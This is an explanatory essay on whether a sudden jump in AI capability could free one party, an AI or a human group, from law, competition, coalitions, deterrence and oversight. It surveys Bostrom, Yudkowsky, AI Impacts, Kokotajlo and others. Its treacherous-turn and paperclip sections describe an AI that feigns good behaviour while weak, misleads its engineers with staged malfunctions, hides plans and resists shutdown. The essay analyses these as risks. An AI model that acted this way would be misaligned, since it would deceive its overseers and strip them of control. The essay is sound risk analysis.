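# Sudden jumps in AI capability and escape from societal constraints: the arguments for and against

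## What keeps powerful agents in check, and what counts as a capability jump?

A capability jump in artificial intelligence (AI) is an advance that lifts some measure of AI performance far above its earlier trend. Researchers who study existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, have argued for years that a large enough jump could make one party too powerful for everyone else to stop. Today, other people can usually stop powerful companies, officials and states. The argument depends on whether that would still be true after a jump.

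### The societal constraints

A large corporation can do things that no individual could, and it pursues goals that few people outside it share. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), by the research group AI Impacts, treats corporations as a test case. They seek power and cause harm, but people and organised groups have so far kept the harm within bounds. AI Impacts concedes that the reasons may not apply to AI, because corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, and may not be clever or coherent enough to break free. Most of the constraints on corporations fall into six categories: law, competition, dependence on other people, coalitions, military deterrence and oversight.

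Law is the most familiar check on powerful agents. A builder who takes a deposit and never starts work can expect a court order and, if he ignores it, officers who seize his van. This works only if the officers and those behind them are stronger than the builder. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained that they normally are because people have "approximate equality". People differ in strength and intelligence, but nobody could dominate the rest for long without help, since even the strongest person has to sleep. Hart reasoned that if some people were vastly more powerful than others, lawbreakers might be stronger than the law's supporters, and trying to punish them would be at least as dangerous as their crimes. The weak would then have to submit to the strong on the best terms they could get.

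Hart saw a real example of this among states. They have differed so much in strength that, in his account, organised sanctions between them were impossible for centuries and international law did not cover the issues they considered vital. Enforcement also requires enough people to accept the rules voluntarily, because otherwise nobody is available to impose them on the rest.

AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals with little supervision, are hard to fit into this account. Kolt (2026) argues in *Superintelligence and Law* that they become subjects of law in practice as soon as they act in the world, because their conduct either complies with the law or breaks it, whatever their legal status. But an AI agent is not a legal person, and a court may struggle to hold its human owner liable for something the agent did on its own. Kolt also expects AI agents to write, interpret and enforce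 law. Some of the law's supporters, in Hart's sense, would then be machines, and how much protection they gave would depend on whose orders they followed.

Competition restrains a business when a rival's product is nearly as good and customers are free to switch. If a bakery doubles its prices, for example, its customers go to the bakery round the corner. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a further mechanism for new technologies in a guest note to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. An inventor usually gains most by selling or leasing the invention to as many people as possible, so it spreads. A small group that keeps its technology to itself will normally do further research more slowly than the rest of the world, which then overtakes it. Christiano allows one exception, when the group's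 technical advantage is big enough to outweigh its small size.

Powerful agents also depend on other people's work and consent. A hospital manager cannot run a ward if the nurses stay at home. AI Impacts compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes almost entirely from what other people have discovered and built, and from what his society permits him to do with it. Even the Manhattan Project, which had some of the best scientists alive, took about a hundred thousand people several years. But dependence protects people only while the powerful have no substitute for them, and it never protected everybody. Hart noted that a ruling group with enough loyal supporters can use the law for "the oppression of numbers with whose support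 it can dispense", and he gave slave-owning societies as an example.

Forming a coalition is an old way to check a powerful agent. In a parliament, several small parties can vote together to stop the largest one from governing alone. The seventeenth-century philosopher Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. A coalition works only if its members are together stronger than the agent they oppose, see the threat in time, and trust one another enough to act. Christiano expects coalitions to form around new technology too, at least in wartime, with allies sharing what they have until at most a handful of factions remain.

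Military deterrence applies mainly between states. A government that claims its neighbour's land refrains from invading because the neighbour or its ally would retaliate. This requires that the ability to retaliate survive the first attack and that the would-be attacker believe the other side would use it. Hart asked, without answering, whether atomic weapons would make states more equal once every state could have them, and so make international law more like criminal law.

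The last check is oversight by owners or regulators, such as a food inspector who can close a dirty kitchen. The inspector has to be able to enter the kitchen, understand what is there and enforce the closure. Enforcement depends on the law, because a restaurant that could safely defy the police could also ignore the inspector's notice.

These constraints depend on one another. Regulators rely on courts, and courts rely on officers who are willing to enforce their rulings. Customers can switch bakeries partly because the law stops one baker from burning down a competitor's shop. The system holds as long as no party can overpower the people who could combine against it or manage without them.

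### How to measure a jump

Many inventions feel sudden, so the argument needs a definition of a capability jump that does not depend on surprise. The usual definition comes from AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can do most of what a human mind can. AI Impacts calls a capability jump a "discontinuity" and defines it as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the level expected from past progress. The size of the jump is the number of years the same advance would have taken at the earlier rate of progress.

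The arithmetic, from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, is short:

size of jump = (new value − previous value) ÷ past yearly progress − years since the previous value

Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, progress had been running at two units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals a hundred years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that have passed gives a jump of 95 years. If a field instead stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress in an afternoon, this method gives a jump of zero years, because the advance only catches up with the old trend.

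AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) classes a jump as moderate if it equals ten to a hundred years' worth of progress, and as large if it equals a hundred or more. A jump is "robust" if it clearly breaks with a well-established trend, rather than with a line drawn through a few scattered points. Applying these criteria takes a good deal of judgment, because the researcher chooses what to measure and decides whether past progress looks linear or exponential. First appearances don't count. The number of scooters of a new brand, for example, always starts at zero, so by the formula the first ones would represent infinitely many years of progress.

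Computer chess provides an example of a small jump. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays chess programs against one another and gives each an Elo rating, which rises as a program beats stronger opponents. The best program's rating had climbed steadily for years. In 2007 it jumped by an amount that would have taken a bit over five years at earlier rates, according to AI Impacts.

A later study, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, dated the jump to 2008 and put it at four years. The association had moved some of the programs to a faster computer at about the time a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took first place. The average program on the list gained 120 points in the change, roughly the amount by which the Swedish jump exceeded those on other rating lists. The other lists also showed a jump without changing their hardware, so the new program was a real advance, but the faster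 computer accounts for part of the Swedish jump. Either figure puts the jump below the ten-year mark, and in practice it meant that one chess program beat the others by more than usual. An argument about escaping the law needs a much bigger jump, on a measure that matters more than chess ratings, such as one party's share of the world's wealth.

### Jumps, fast progress and intelligence explosions

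People discussing "sudden" AI progress often confuse a capability jump with fast continuous progress, which passes quickly through every intermediate level. Progress would be fast but continuous if a slightly better system appeared every few weeks, and within a year AI went from matching a junior programmer to matching the best programmer alive. It would be a jump if the best existing system matched a junior programmer and the next one matched the best programmer alive.

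The formula alone is not always enough to distinguish a true jump from fast but steady progress. Suppose a score has been rising by ten points a year and then climbs 200 points, evenly, over twelve months. A researcher who checks once a year finds twenty years of progress in one and records a jump of nineteen years. A researcher who checks monthly finds about seventeen points in the first month, a jump of nineteen months, and by the third month would be treating the steeper climb as the new trend. In practice, the difference is whether slightly weaker systems came first. If they did, other people probably had some of them, and regulators and rivals had something to learn from. After a true jump, nobody outside the developer has dealt with anything close to the new system.

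An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that each improvement speeds up the next. The term describes a cause of progress rather than the shape of its graph. AI Impacts points out that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the one before, though a loop that sped up enough might look like one to the people living through it. A jump could also come from a single new idea, without a feedback loop.

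Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. This definition covers both short and long periods, and both smooth and uneven progress.

### Who gets ahead, and of whom

In this argument, the party is whoever gains from the jump, which could be an AI system, a group of AI systems acting together, a company, a state or a small group of people. It has to be able to act as one. Grace observes that AI systems could together outperform all of humanity without anyone being in charge, because different people might control different copies. She calls this the usual outcome for a new technology. The party also need not include everyone who built the system. Bostrom distinguishes the group that works on a project from the group that controls it, which can be far smaller.

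A party's lead over its nearest rival can be measured in time (the rival needs six months to reach the leader's current level) or as a ratio of capability (the leader can do twice as much). A six-month lead is a much larger advantage in capability when capability doubles every week than when it doubles every decade.

If the lead is large enough, the party has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which Grace's guide defines as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". A firm that dominates its market or a country with the best army does not meet this definition. AI Impacts suggests that a party could arguably gain such an advantage only through a large discontinuity, but doubts that AI is especially likely to produce one.

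The argument is that societal constraints work only while no party is far stronger than everyone who might act against it. A big enough capability jump could give one party a decisive strategic advantage before the others had time to catch up or combine. Nothing outside that party could then make it obey a law, keep a bargain or give the power back. The party may be AI systems with goals of their own, as in AI Impacts' *Scenario* of malign AI agents that take control of the future, or people whose AI does exactly what they tell it to.

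## How is a jump supposed to free one party from constraint?

A capability jump is a technical event and escape from the law is a political outcome, so several things have to be true before one leads to the other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the fullest defence of the link in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing for most of the steps in separate chapters. Written out as premises, with a note of who argues for each, the argument is:

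1. A capability jump occurs in AI. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, both argue that this could happen.
2. One party gets the new capability before anyone else. Bostrom argues for this.
3. That party's lead lasts longer than other people need to respond. Bostrom argues that rival projects may be too slow to catch up. Extending this to courts, regulators and coalitions is a reconstruction.
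4. The party can turn its capability into power over money, weapons and people. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both argue for this.
5. The party wants to use that power, even where the constraints forbid it. Bostrom argues for this where the party is an AI system. For companies and states it is mostly a reconstruction.
6. So the constraints stop working on that party. Bostrom concludes that nobody could stop an AI with a decisive strategic advantage. Putting this in terms of law, competition and the other societal constraints is a reconstruction.

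The conclusion needs all five premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. As an invented example, if each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 17%.

### From a jump to power

Yudkowsky argued for the jump several years before Bostrom's book. In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which fizzles out below a certain threshold and sustains itself above it. An AI that improves itself might cross a similar threshold and make a huge jump in intelligence. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post from December of the same year, Yudkowsky expects a process that is good at improving other processes either to stall or to explode when somebody turns it on itself, and thinks progress at anything like a human pace is very unlikely.

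Bostrom framed the argument around rival projects. Grace's summary of the chapter shows that it requires a large gap between the leading project and the others. A jump is one way to create that gap. Grace mentions two more: extremely fast progress, and one project growing consistently faster than the rest for a time.

The gap gives one party an advantage only if that party keeps its AI to itself. Grace suspects that developers will find it easy to choose between selling and hoarding, because one will obviously be better in their circumstances. The inventor of writing might reasonably have seen it as a way to get far ahead of everyone else, but would probably have gained little by keeping it secret, since a script has little use if nobody else can read it.

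Whether the lead lasts depends partly on governments. Bostrom thinks states may want to monitor AI projects, or take them over, if they see an intelligence explosion coming. They can easily find a very large project, but may not find a small one that has been secret from the start. Officials may also miss the danger altogether if companies and academics insist there isn't any. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked at what stage an AI would start to act faster than governments, which take weeks or months to react, and left the question open.

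Many people expect that there will always be other projects only slightly less powerful than the front-runner, and that these will form coalitions against it, as Daniel Kokotajlo describes in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). RAND, an American research institute, finds a similar split over AGI. Some people expect rivals to invest and imitate until the lead is gone, while others think the leader could entrench itself permanently. RAND notes that both sides often rely on intuition.

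Turning capability into power also takes more than thinking. Yudkowsky wrote that if all astronomers thought twice as fast, they would just be twice as frustrated about telescope time. A fast-thinking AI without laboratories or factories would have the same problem. He compared it to a high-speed civilisation in a box with slow internet access. He suggested that one way for the AI to overcome this limit was to work out the shapes of proteins by thought alone. Molecular nanotechnology (machines that work at the scale of single molecules) would then be "liable to follow very soon thereafter".

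Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem for single proteins in 2020, and the nanotechnology has not followed. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's prediction, because he was thinking of an AI that could also exploit the result, which AlphaFold cannot do. But it suggests that even a famous scientific breakthrough may give its owner little power over anyone.

The party also has to want to use its power. For AI systems, Bostrom relies on two claims. A very intelligent AI could have almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis), and having more resources helps with most goals (instrumental convergence). In the standard example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to seize people's wealth and to stop anyone from switching it off. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* (2024) quotes the passage where Bostrom combines these claims with a decisive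 strategic advantage and concludes that humanity could easily go extinct.

Grace thinks that whether an AI would try to take over depends on how hard a takeover would be. In a 2022 piece for AI Impacts, she pointed out that controlling the universe would help somewhat in finding a good romance, but it would take so much effort and so many resources that nobody looking for love considers it. An AI would probably find a takeover easier than a person would, but perhaps not easy enough to make it the best plan. A jump also matters here because a takeover becomes easier the further ahead the AI is.

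People with a large advantage do not always use it. The United States had the world's only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it built its own. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls his logic sound and says that the Americans held back because they "weren't psychos". It adds that a state with superintelligence might be able to change a rival's regime without bloodshed, and would then be more tempted to act. Bostrom expected human groups to be less likely than a superintelligence to use a decisive advantage to set up a single world authority.

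Some people want their country to have such a lead. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, sees "robust military superiority" as one source of American leverage after AGI, along with offering other countries a share of the benefits. A government with this plan intends to use its lead abroad but may still obey its own courts, so a jump could free it from deterrence by other countries without freeing it from domestic law.

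### Three jobs for the jump

Tom Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, identifies three ways Bostrom's case depends on the jump: it allows a single AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, it prevents people from solving the alignment problem (the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) by trial and error, and it makes a treacherous turn likely. Adamczewski, who did the work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers the jump essential to Bostrom's conclusion that an existential catastrophe is a likely outcome.

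An AI with a decisive strategic advantage would be so much stronger than everyone else that competition, coalitions and deterrence would no longer constrain it. The loss of trial and error and the treacherous turn mainly concern the AI's own developers, and explain how their oversight could fail while they still believed it was working.

Engineers usually make a technology safe by first seeing it go wrong on a small scale. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, another researcher at the institute, expects the same of AI if progress is gradual. Mild versions of a safety problem would show up before catastrophic ones, and institutions would have time to prepare. Garfinkel concedes that seeing a problem coming doesn't solve it, as climate change shows, but thinks people are still much better off than if the climate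 had changed overnight.

The essay *Continuity Assumptions* adds that if AI progress is gradual, people could first align a system about as powerful as themselves and then try to preserve that alignment in its successors. After a large jump, they would have no intermediate system to practise on, and their first serious mistake could be with an AI they could not switch off.

### The treacherous turn

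In a treacherous turn, an AI behaves well while it is weak and acts on other goals once it is strong enough. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, presents a scenario that begins with driverless trucks and military drones that sometimes kill people by mistake. As the machines get smarter, the accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then builds a general AI and tests it in a closed environment, where it behaves better as its intelligence grows. The researchers release it, with disastrous consequences. Their test results were accurate, but the AI was too weak during testing to gain by misbehaving.

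Bostrom suggests that the AI might deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way so that engineers would learn the wrong lesson and put more trust in a successor with similar goals. The AI might also start without a plan. If its goal were to make its sponsor happy, it would at first be helpful and earn money, because nothing else within its power would work as well. Later it might become clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better, and hide the idea until nobody could stop it.

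*Treacherous Turn*, an explainer on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that an agent below a certain level of capability trades and cooperates with others to get what it wants, but above that level it can take things by force and resist attempts to shut it down. This is close to Hart's view that law depends on people being roughly equal in strength. It also means that a long record of keeping bargains is weak evidence about what an agent will do when it no longer needs them.

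A treacherous turn is a sudden change in behaviour that doesn't strictly require a sudden change in capability. An AI could improve smoothly until betrayal became advantageous. In Bostrom's story, AI improves gradually for years. The jump matters because it removes the warning signs. In a comment on Adamczewski's summary of the essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reasons that without a jump, people would presumably see weaker systems try to deceive them and fail.

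Warning signs help only if people can act on them. Shah doubts that spotting a misaligned AI early would make it easy to fix. The system might also be "aligned enough" at that stage for its owners to keep using it. Gradual progress would therefore make a treacherous turn less surprising but might not prevent it.

### The leading AI, the next AI and humans

Shah also distinguishes two gaps in capability. A decisive strategic advantage depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of the next most capable, while whether humans in general lose control of the future depends on how far AI is ahead of humans.

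Suppose people score 1 on some scale of capability, and three AI systems with different owners score 95, 98 and 100. The leader can't dominate the other two, which could probably stop it by working together. Yet all three are far beyond any human judge or inspector. If a jump takes the leader from 100 to 10,000, it is far ahead of the other two as well.

Shah thinks only the gap between the leading AI and the next one requires some sort of discontinuity. This may be slightly too strong, since Grace points out that very fast or consistently faster growth could also open that gap. The gap between AI and humans can open without a jump, through many small improvements that every developer shares.

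Some societal constraints depend on the gap between the leader and its rivals, and others on the gap between AI and humans. Competition, coalitions and deterrence can still restrain the leader as long as its rivals are close behind, even if they are all AIs. Human oversight and dependence on human labour weaken as AI overtakes humans, however many rivals there are. Law depends on both gaps, because police and courts could keep enforcing it with AI's help if their AI was loyal and about as capable as the lawbreaker's. Close rivals protect people only if some of them are on people's side, since three evenly matched AI systems could keep one another in check and still ignore everyone else.

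The general case for AI risk allows for either gap. AI Impacts describes a rapid route, on which one AI destroys humanity, and a gradual one, on which AI systems accumulate power because their intelligence helps them get it. Even the rapid route doesn't always need a jump, since a mind only slightly better than a human one might be able to invent some extremely destructive technology. So doubts about jumps weaken the claim that one party will escape everybody else's constraints much more than they weaken the claim that AI is dangerous.

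### Why haven't corporations escaped?

In 2022 Grace tested the general case for AI risk by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations are also powerful and have their own goals, and nobody knows how to give one exactly the right goals. The same reasoning implies that they will take control of the future and ruin it, but few people think so. AI Impacts concludes that anyone making the argument about AI has to identify what keeps corporations in check and show that it does not apply to AI. Grace and two co-authors still listed this as an open problem in 2024.

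A capability jump could distinguish an AI from a corporation. A corporation normally grows over years, by hiring people and buying machines that are also available to its competitors. In Shah's terms, it has a large lead over any individual but seldom over every other corporation, let alone the state, and the lack of a large lead over these rivals has been enough to keep it under control. An AI that had just made a very large jump would have no near rivals. This answers Grace's objection, but it makes the case for AI risk depend on how likely such a jump is.

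AI may also differ from corporations in how much it relies on people's cooperation. A corporation's employees can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or resign. If AI systems did the work, their owner would need far fewer people's consent. In Grace's summary, Bostrom lists AI solutions to problems of loyalty among the things that could widen a project's lead. The party with the AI may well be a corporation itself, in which case it would no longer have to worry about its staff.

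Human organisations are also bad at pooling their members' intelligence. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against more than fifty thousand people, who voted on their moves with advice from five strong players. The crowd played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won. Yudkowsky attributed the crowd's loss partly to the limits of speech, since one member could not copy a skill or a half-finished analysis into another's head. Copies of an AI could share skills and analysis in something like this way. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the crowd's discussions during the game, which weakens the example.

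Even without a jump, an organisation of AI systems might therefore be much more capable than a corporation of the same size and much less dependent on human goodwill. It would be harder to restrain from the inside. But a competitor with similar AI would have the same advantages and could still restrain it from the outside.

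## How far ahead would one party have to be?

Close rivals help to restrain a powerful corporation, so the argument for escape depends on how far ahead a party would have to be before its rivals could no longer restrain it. Months alone are not a sufficient measure of that lead, because the same number of months gives a larger advantage when capability is growing faster.

### From months to multiples

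Suppose capability doubles every D months and the leader is L months ahead. The leader has then been through L ÷ D more doublings than its rival, so

ratio of capability = 2^(L/D)

| Doubling time | 2-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 4 times | 16 times |
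| 1 month | 4 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

The six-month row is probably closest to the present. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), cites an estimate that improvements in AI software have recently had the same effect as doubling computing power about every six months. If AI took over the research, the doubling time might fall to one or two months. A six-month lead would then make the leader 8 to 64 times as capable as its rival, rather than twice as capable.

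The lead is measured in effective computing power, which is how much hardware it would take to get the same results with the old software. A 64-fold lead doesn't mean 64 times as much money or military strength. An AI with twice the effective computing power may do only slightly better on an exam.

A one-off jump multiplies the leader's capability once, by a factor J, and afterwards everyone improves at the old pace. If the parties were level before the jump, the leader stays J times as capable as its rivals until they copy whatever caused it. If capability doubles every six months, an eightfold jump equals three doublings, so rivals who had to work everything out for themselves would need eighteen months to reach the level the leader has just reached. Rivals who could copy the new method in four months would be level again by then.

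SemiAnalysis, in *Are open models catching up*, sees the history of language models as a series of jumps. A leading laboratory finds something new, such as training models to reason at length before answering, and pulls ahead. The others then work out what it did and close the gap. To escape societal constraints through such a jump, the leader would have to use its advantage to gain something lasting before the others caught up.

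### One party against everyone else

If its rivals can combine, a party has to outmatch all of them together. A party with 20% of the world's computing power faces opponents with 80%, so it has to use its share four times as well to match them. With 5% it has to use its share 19 times as well, and with 1%, 99 times as well.

A fourfold advantage is two doublings, which requires a lead of about a year at the present pace, or two months if capability doubled every month. A party with 1% of the computing power would need a lead of about forty months at the present pace, or just under seven months at the faster one.

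Small teams would need a much larger gain in productivity. In the discussion under Grace's 2014 reading guide, one participant discussed the claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. He allowed that if AI research suddenly turned out to matter far more than anyone had thought, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might have 90% of the resources that mattered. He thought this unlikely unless the change was both abrupt and unexpected.

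All these sums depend on capability adding up, so that two systems scoring 50 are as good as one scoring 100. That is roughly true for work that splits into many separate pieces, such as checking a million lines of code for mistakes, but not for problems that need a single very good idea. Two people who can each jump one metre can't clear a two-metre bar together. Kasparov beat a crowd of fifty thousand at chess. On such problems, a party with a small share of the world's computers might beat everyone else combined. Its rivals may also distrust one another too much to pool their resources.

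The assumption can also overstate the leader's advantage. Other people own mines, ports and chip factories, and better software doesn't replace these overnight. The participant in the 2014 discussion suggested that a party could get around this by stealing, or by targeting only the major armies, instead of outproducing the world. Christiano thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with seizing theirs.

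### Kokotajlo's argument and its mistake

If the leader must be several times as capable as everyone else, a sudden jump seems the obvious way to gain that lead. Kokotajlo's 2019 essay for AI Impacts argued that gradual progress could also produce it. He started from Christiano's slogan that the arrival of AI will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. On that assumption, he estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over the world.

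His evidence came from military history. He wrote that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that fighter planes built thirty years apart would be just as badly matched. He concluded that a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world at several points in the last three centuries. None got that far ahead, because several powers advanced together and kept one another in check. But if everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a thirty-year lead shrinks to roughly four months to three years, and technology companies quite often have leads that long.

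Many people object that no single project could innovate faster than the rest of the world put together. Kokotajlo answered that it wouldn't have to, because each project can use every published idea plus its own secret ones. Suppose the world has published 1,000 ideas, the leader has 50 secret ones, and each of twenty rivals has 30. The rivals have up to 600 secrets between them, but each can use only 1,030 ideas, while the leader can use 1,050.

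Secrets leak, and a company that sells nothing needs outside funding. Kokotajlo expected neither problem to get 10 to 100 times worse, since spies and employees would still be human and investors already support AI companies through years of losses. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought secrets leak far more from a whole economy than from one company.

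Some of this argument is shaky. Kokotajlo imagined the leader's advantage narrowing to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed of that period, six months is equivalent to 5 to 50 years, and five years is well short of the thirty he needed. The thirty-year figure also comes from great powers, which started with a large share of the world's wealth and soldiers, so a company would presumably need a longer lead. Secrecy also gets more expensive as growth speeds up, because firms that sell their products can reinvest the money in a booming economy.

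Kokotajlo considered the objection that the other projects would unite and stop sharing their work with the leader. He expected this to be harder than an ordinary trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would be another project, and could itself gain a decisive strategic advantage. He conceded quite a lot with this reply, because a coalition of most of the world is one of the societal constraints, and its victory would mean that the constraint had worked, at least if its members went on sharing power.

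In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, Kokotajlo explained the serious mistake he had found in his own argument, which was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 30 secret ideas and its rivals gain ten new ideas a month, so they need three months to catch up. If the rivals start to gain a hundred ideas a month, they need only nine days, and the leader would need 300 secret ideas to stay three months ahead.

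He compared two projects to identical cars speeding up on the ramp to a motorway. The distance between them grows, but a car that set off three seconds earlier stays three seconds ahead. If 90% of the acceleration comes instead from a strong wind pushing both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks a great deal. The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use.

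The same problem affects the table above. The leader becomes 64 times as capable as its rival only if its lead stays at six months while the doubling time falls from six months to one. That could happen if each project speeds itself up with its own discoveries, like the cars in still air. If nearly all the discoveries are public, the lead also shrinks to one month, and the leader is still only twice as capable as its rival.

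Kokotajlo now thought that when many projects share in the progress, this automatically works against any single winner, and he said in the comments that the core argument of his essay "has been overturned". He didn't give up the conclusion entirely, and thought it would probably be enough for one company to do 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but didn't think a company could.

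### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might not need to win a war. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could simply become so rich that nobody else mattered. (Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

Economies now grow roughly exponentially, so when two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio of their outputs stays constant. After AGI, a country could turn its output directly into more workers, in the form of AI systems and robots, and its growth rate might rise with its size. If two isolated countries had outputs of 2 and 1, and each had a percentage growth rate proportional to its output, the smaller would reach only about 1.8 by the time the larger had grown tenfold, to 20. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

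Trade changes the calculation, because countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. So the leader has to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would put the American share at about 70%. Together, the United States and its allies already produce more than half.

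Davidson is most convinced by the objection that others could copy the leader's technology, since they can buy a product and take it apart instead of having to invent it. AGI would also be most valuable when combined with factories and workers, most of which are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to advise German factories, for example, and those factories would build the new robots. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

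If such an effort comes, he expects it to come from an American-led bloc that shuts out authoritarian states or from a small group that has seized power. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes a plan to establish global dominance through technology exports, which would help the technology spread, but American export controls on AI chips currently slow that spread.

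A single company would have a harder time overtaking the rest of the world. Davidson imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI, $1 trillion worth of machinery and nine months before its rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. To overtake it in that time, the company would have to double its machinery every month, ending with $512 trillion worth. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, and originally thought growth this fast was unlikely. He later called it more plausible, assuming that a burst of AI-driven software research would come first.

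In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo argued that if the leader's technology advanced a hundred times faster than normal, its new products would be obsolete by the time human engineers elsewhere had copied them, because taking a product apart and copying it would still take months or years. Davidson answered that the copiers would have AI too, so copying might speed up as much as inventing.

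The dispute then shifted to how much worse the copiers' AI would be. Davidson considered *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, in which AI research speeds up enormously. He estimated that at that pace, a six-month lead would mean about a million times more effective computing power, with a doubling every nine days. He agreed that the copiers might well be too slow. But he expected software progress to level off eventually, leaving them with AI about as good as the leader's. If building the new factories took many more years, the copiers could still catch up.

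Kokotajlo also tried to show that a small country could win. He imagined Israel with a six-month lead and 5% of the world's computing power, and the United States with more than ten times as much. He dropped the example because he thought the Americans would catch up quickly. In its replacement, he stipulated that the United States would need six more months to build a superintelligence. So even someone who expects very fast progress thinks a large share of the world's computing power gives a follower considerable protection.

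### Why some leads grow

Sytsma's study models this contest between a leading and a following bloc. The leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which then fades. The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in AI capability, use of AI across the economy, and hardware. Followers tend to close each gap by imitating and investing. But the gaps also widen one another, because using AI widely produces experience that improves it, better AI encourages wider use, and the profits pay for more hardware.

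If these feedbacks are strong enough, even a modest head start keeps growing. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, AI is no more productive than a human worker, and each gap would shrink by 20% a year if nothing else affected it. The leader still pulls away over twenty years because use and quality reinforce each other so strongly. In this model, an intelligence explosion would be enough to produce lasting dominance, but it isn't necessary.

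Nobody has measured the most important feedbacks, so Sytsma tested a range of values, from no effect to a very large one. The results show that a lead could become entrenched, but not how likely this is. They are also a reason to consider more than the quality of the AI models. In a companion article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma points out that a follower with equally good AI may still lack the data centres to run it and the businesses that know how to use it.

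### How long leads last today

The top American laboratories are very close in capability. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single capability index. In spring 2026 the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored about 159, 157 and 156, and the uncertainty in each score was larger than the differences between them. These scores are for released models, though, and any of the companies could have had a stronger one in-house.

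Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are somewhat further behind. Many of the best come from Chinese companies. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. For cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, the figure was six to seven months in October 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten for earlier models.

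*How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by eight to ten months on tests with private questions, but by only four to six on public ones. Developers may be preparing their models for the public tests, so the longer figure is probably a better guide to the lag on real work.

If capability doubles every six months, a lag of four to ten months makes the leaders about 1.6 to 3.2 times as capable as the followers. Even a 3.2-fold advantage is less than the fourfold advantage that a party with a fifth of the world's computing power would need to match everyone else combined. The leading laboratories also compete with one another, and the gaps between them are much smaller.

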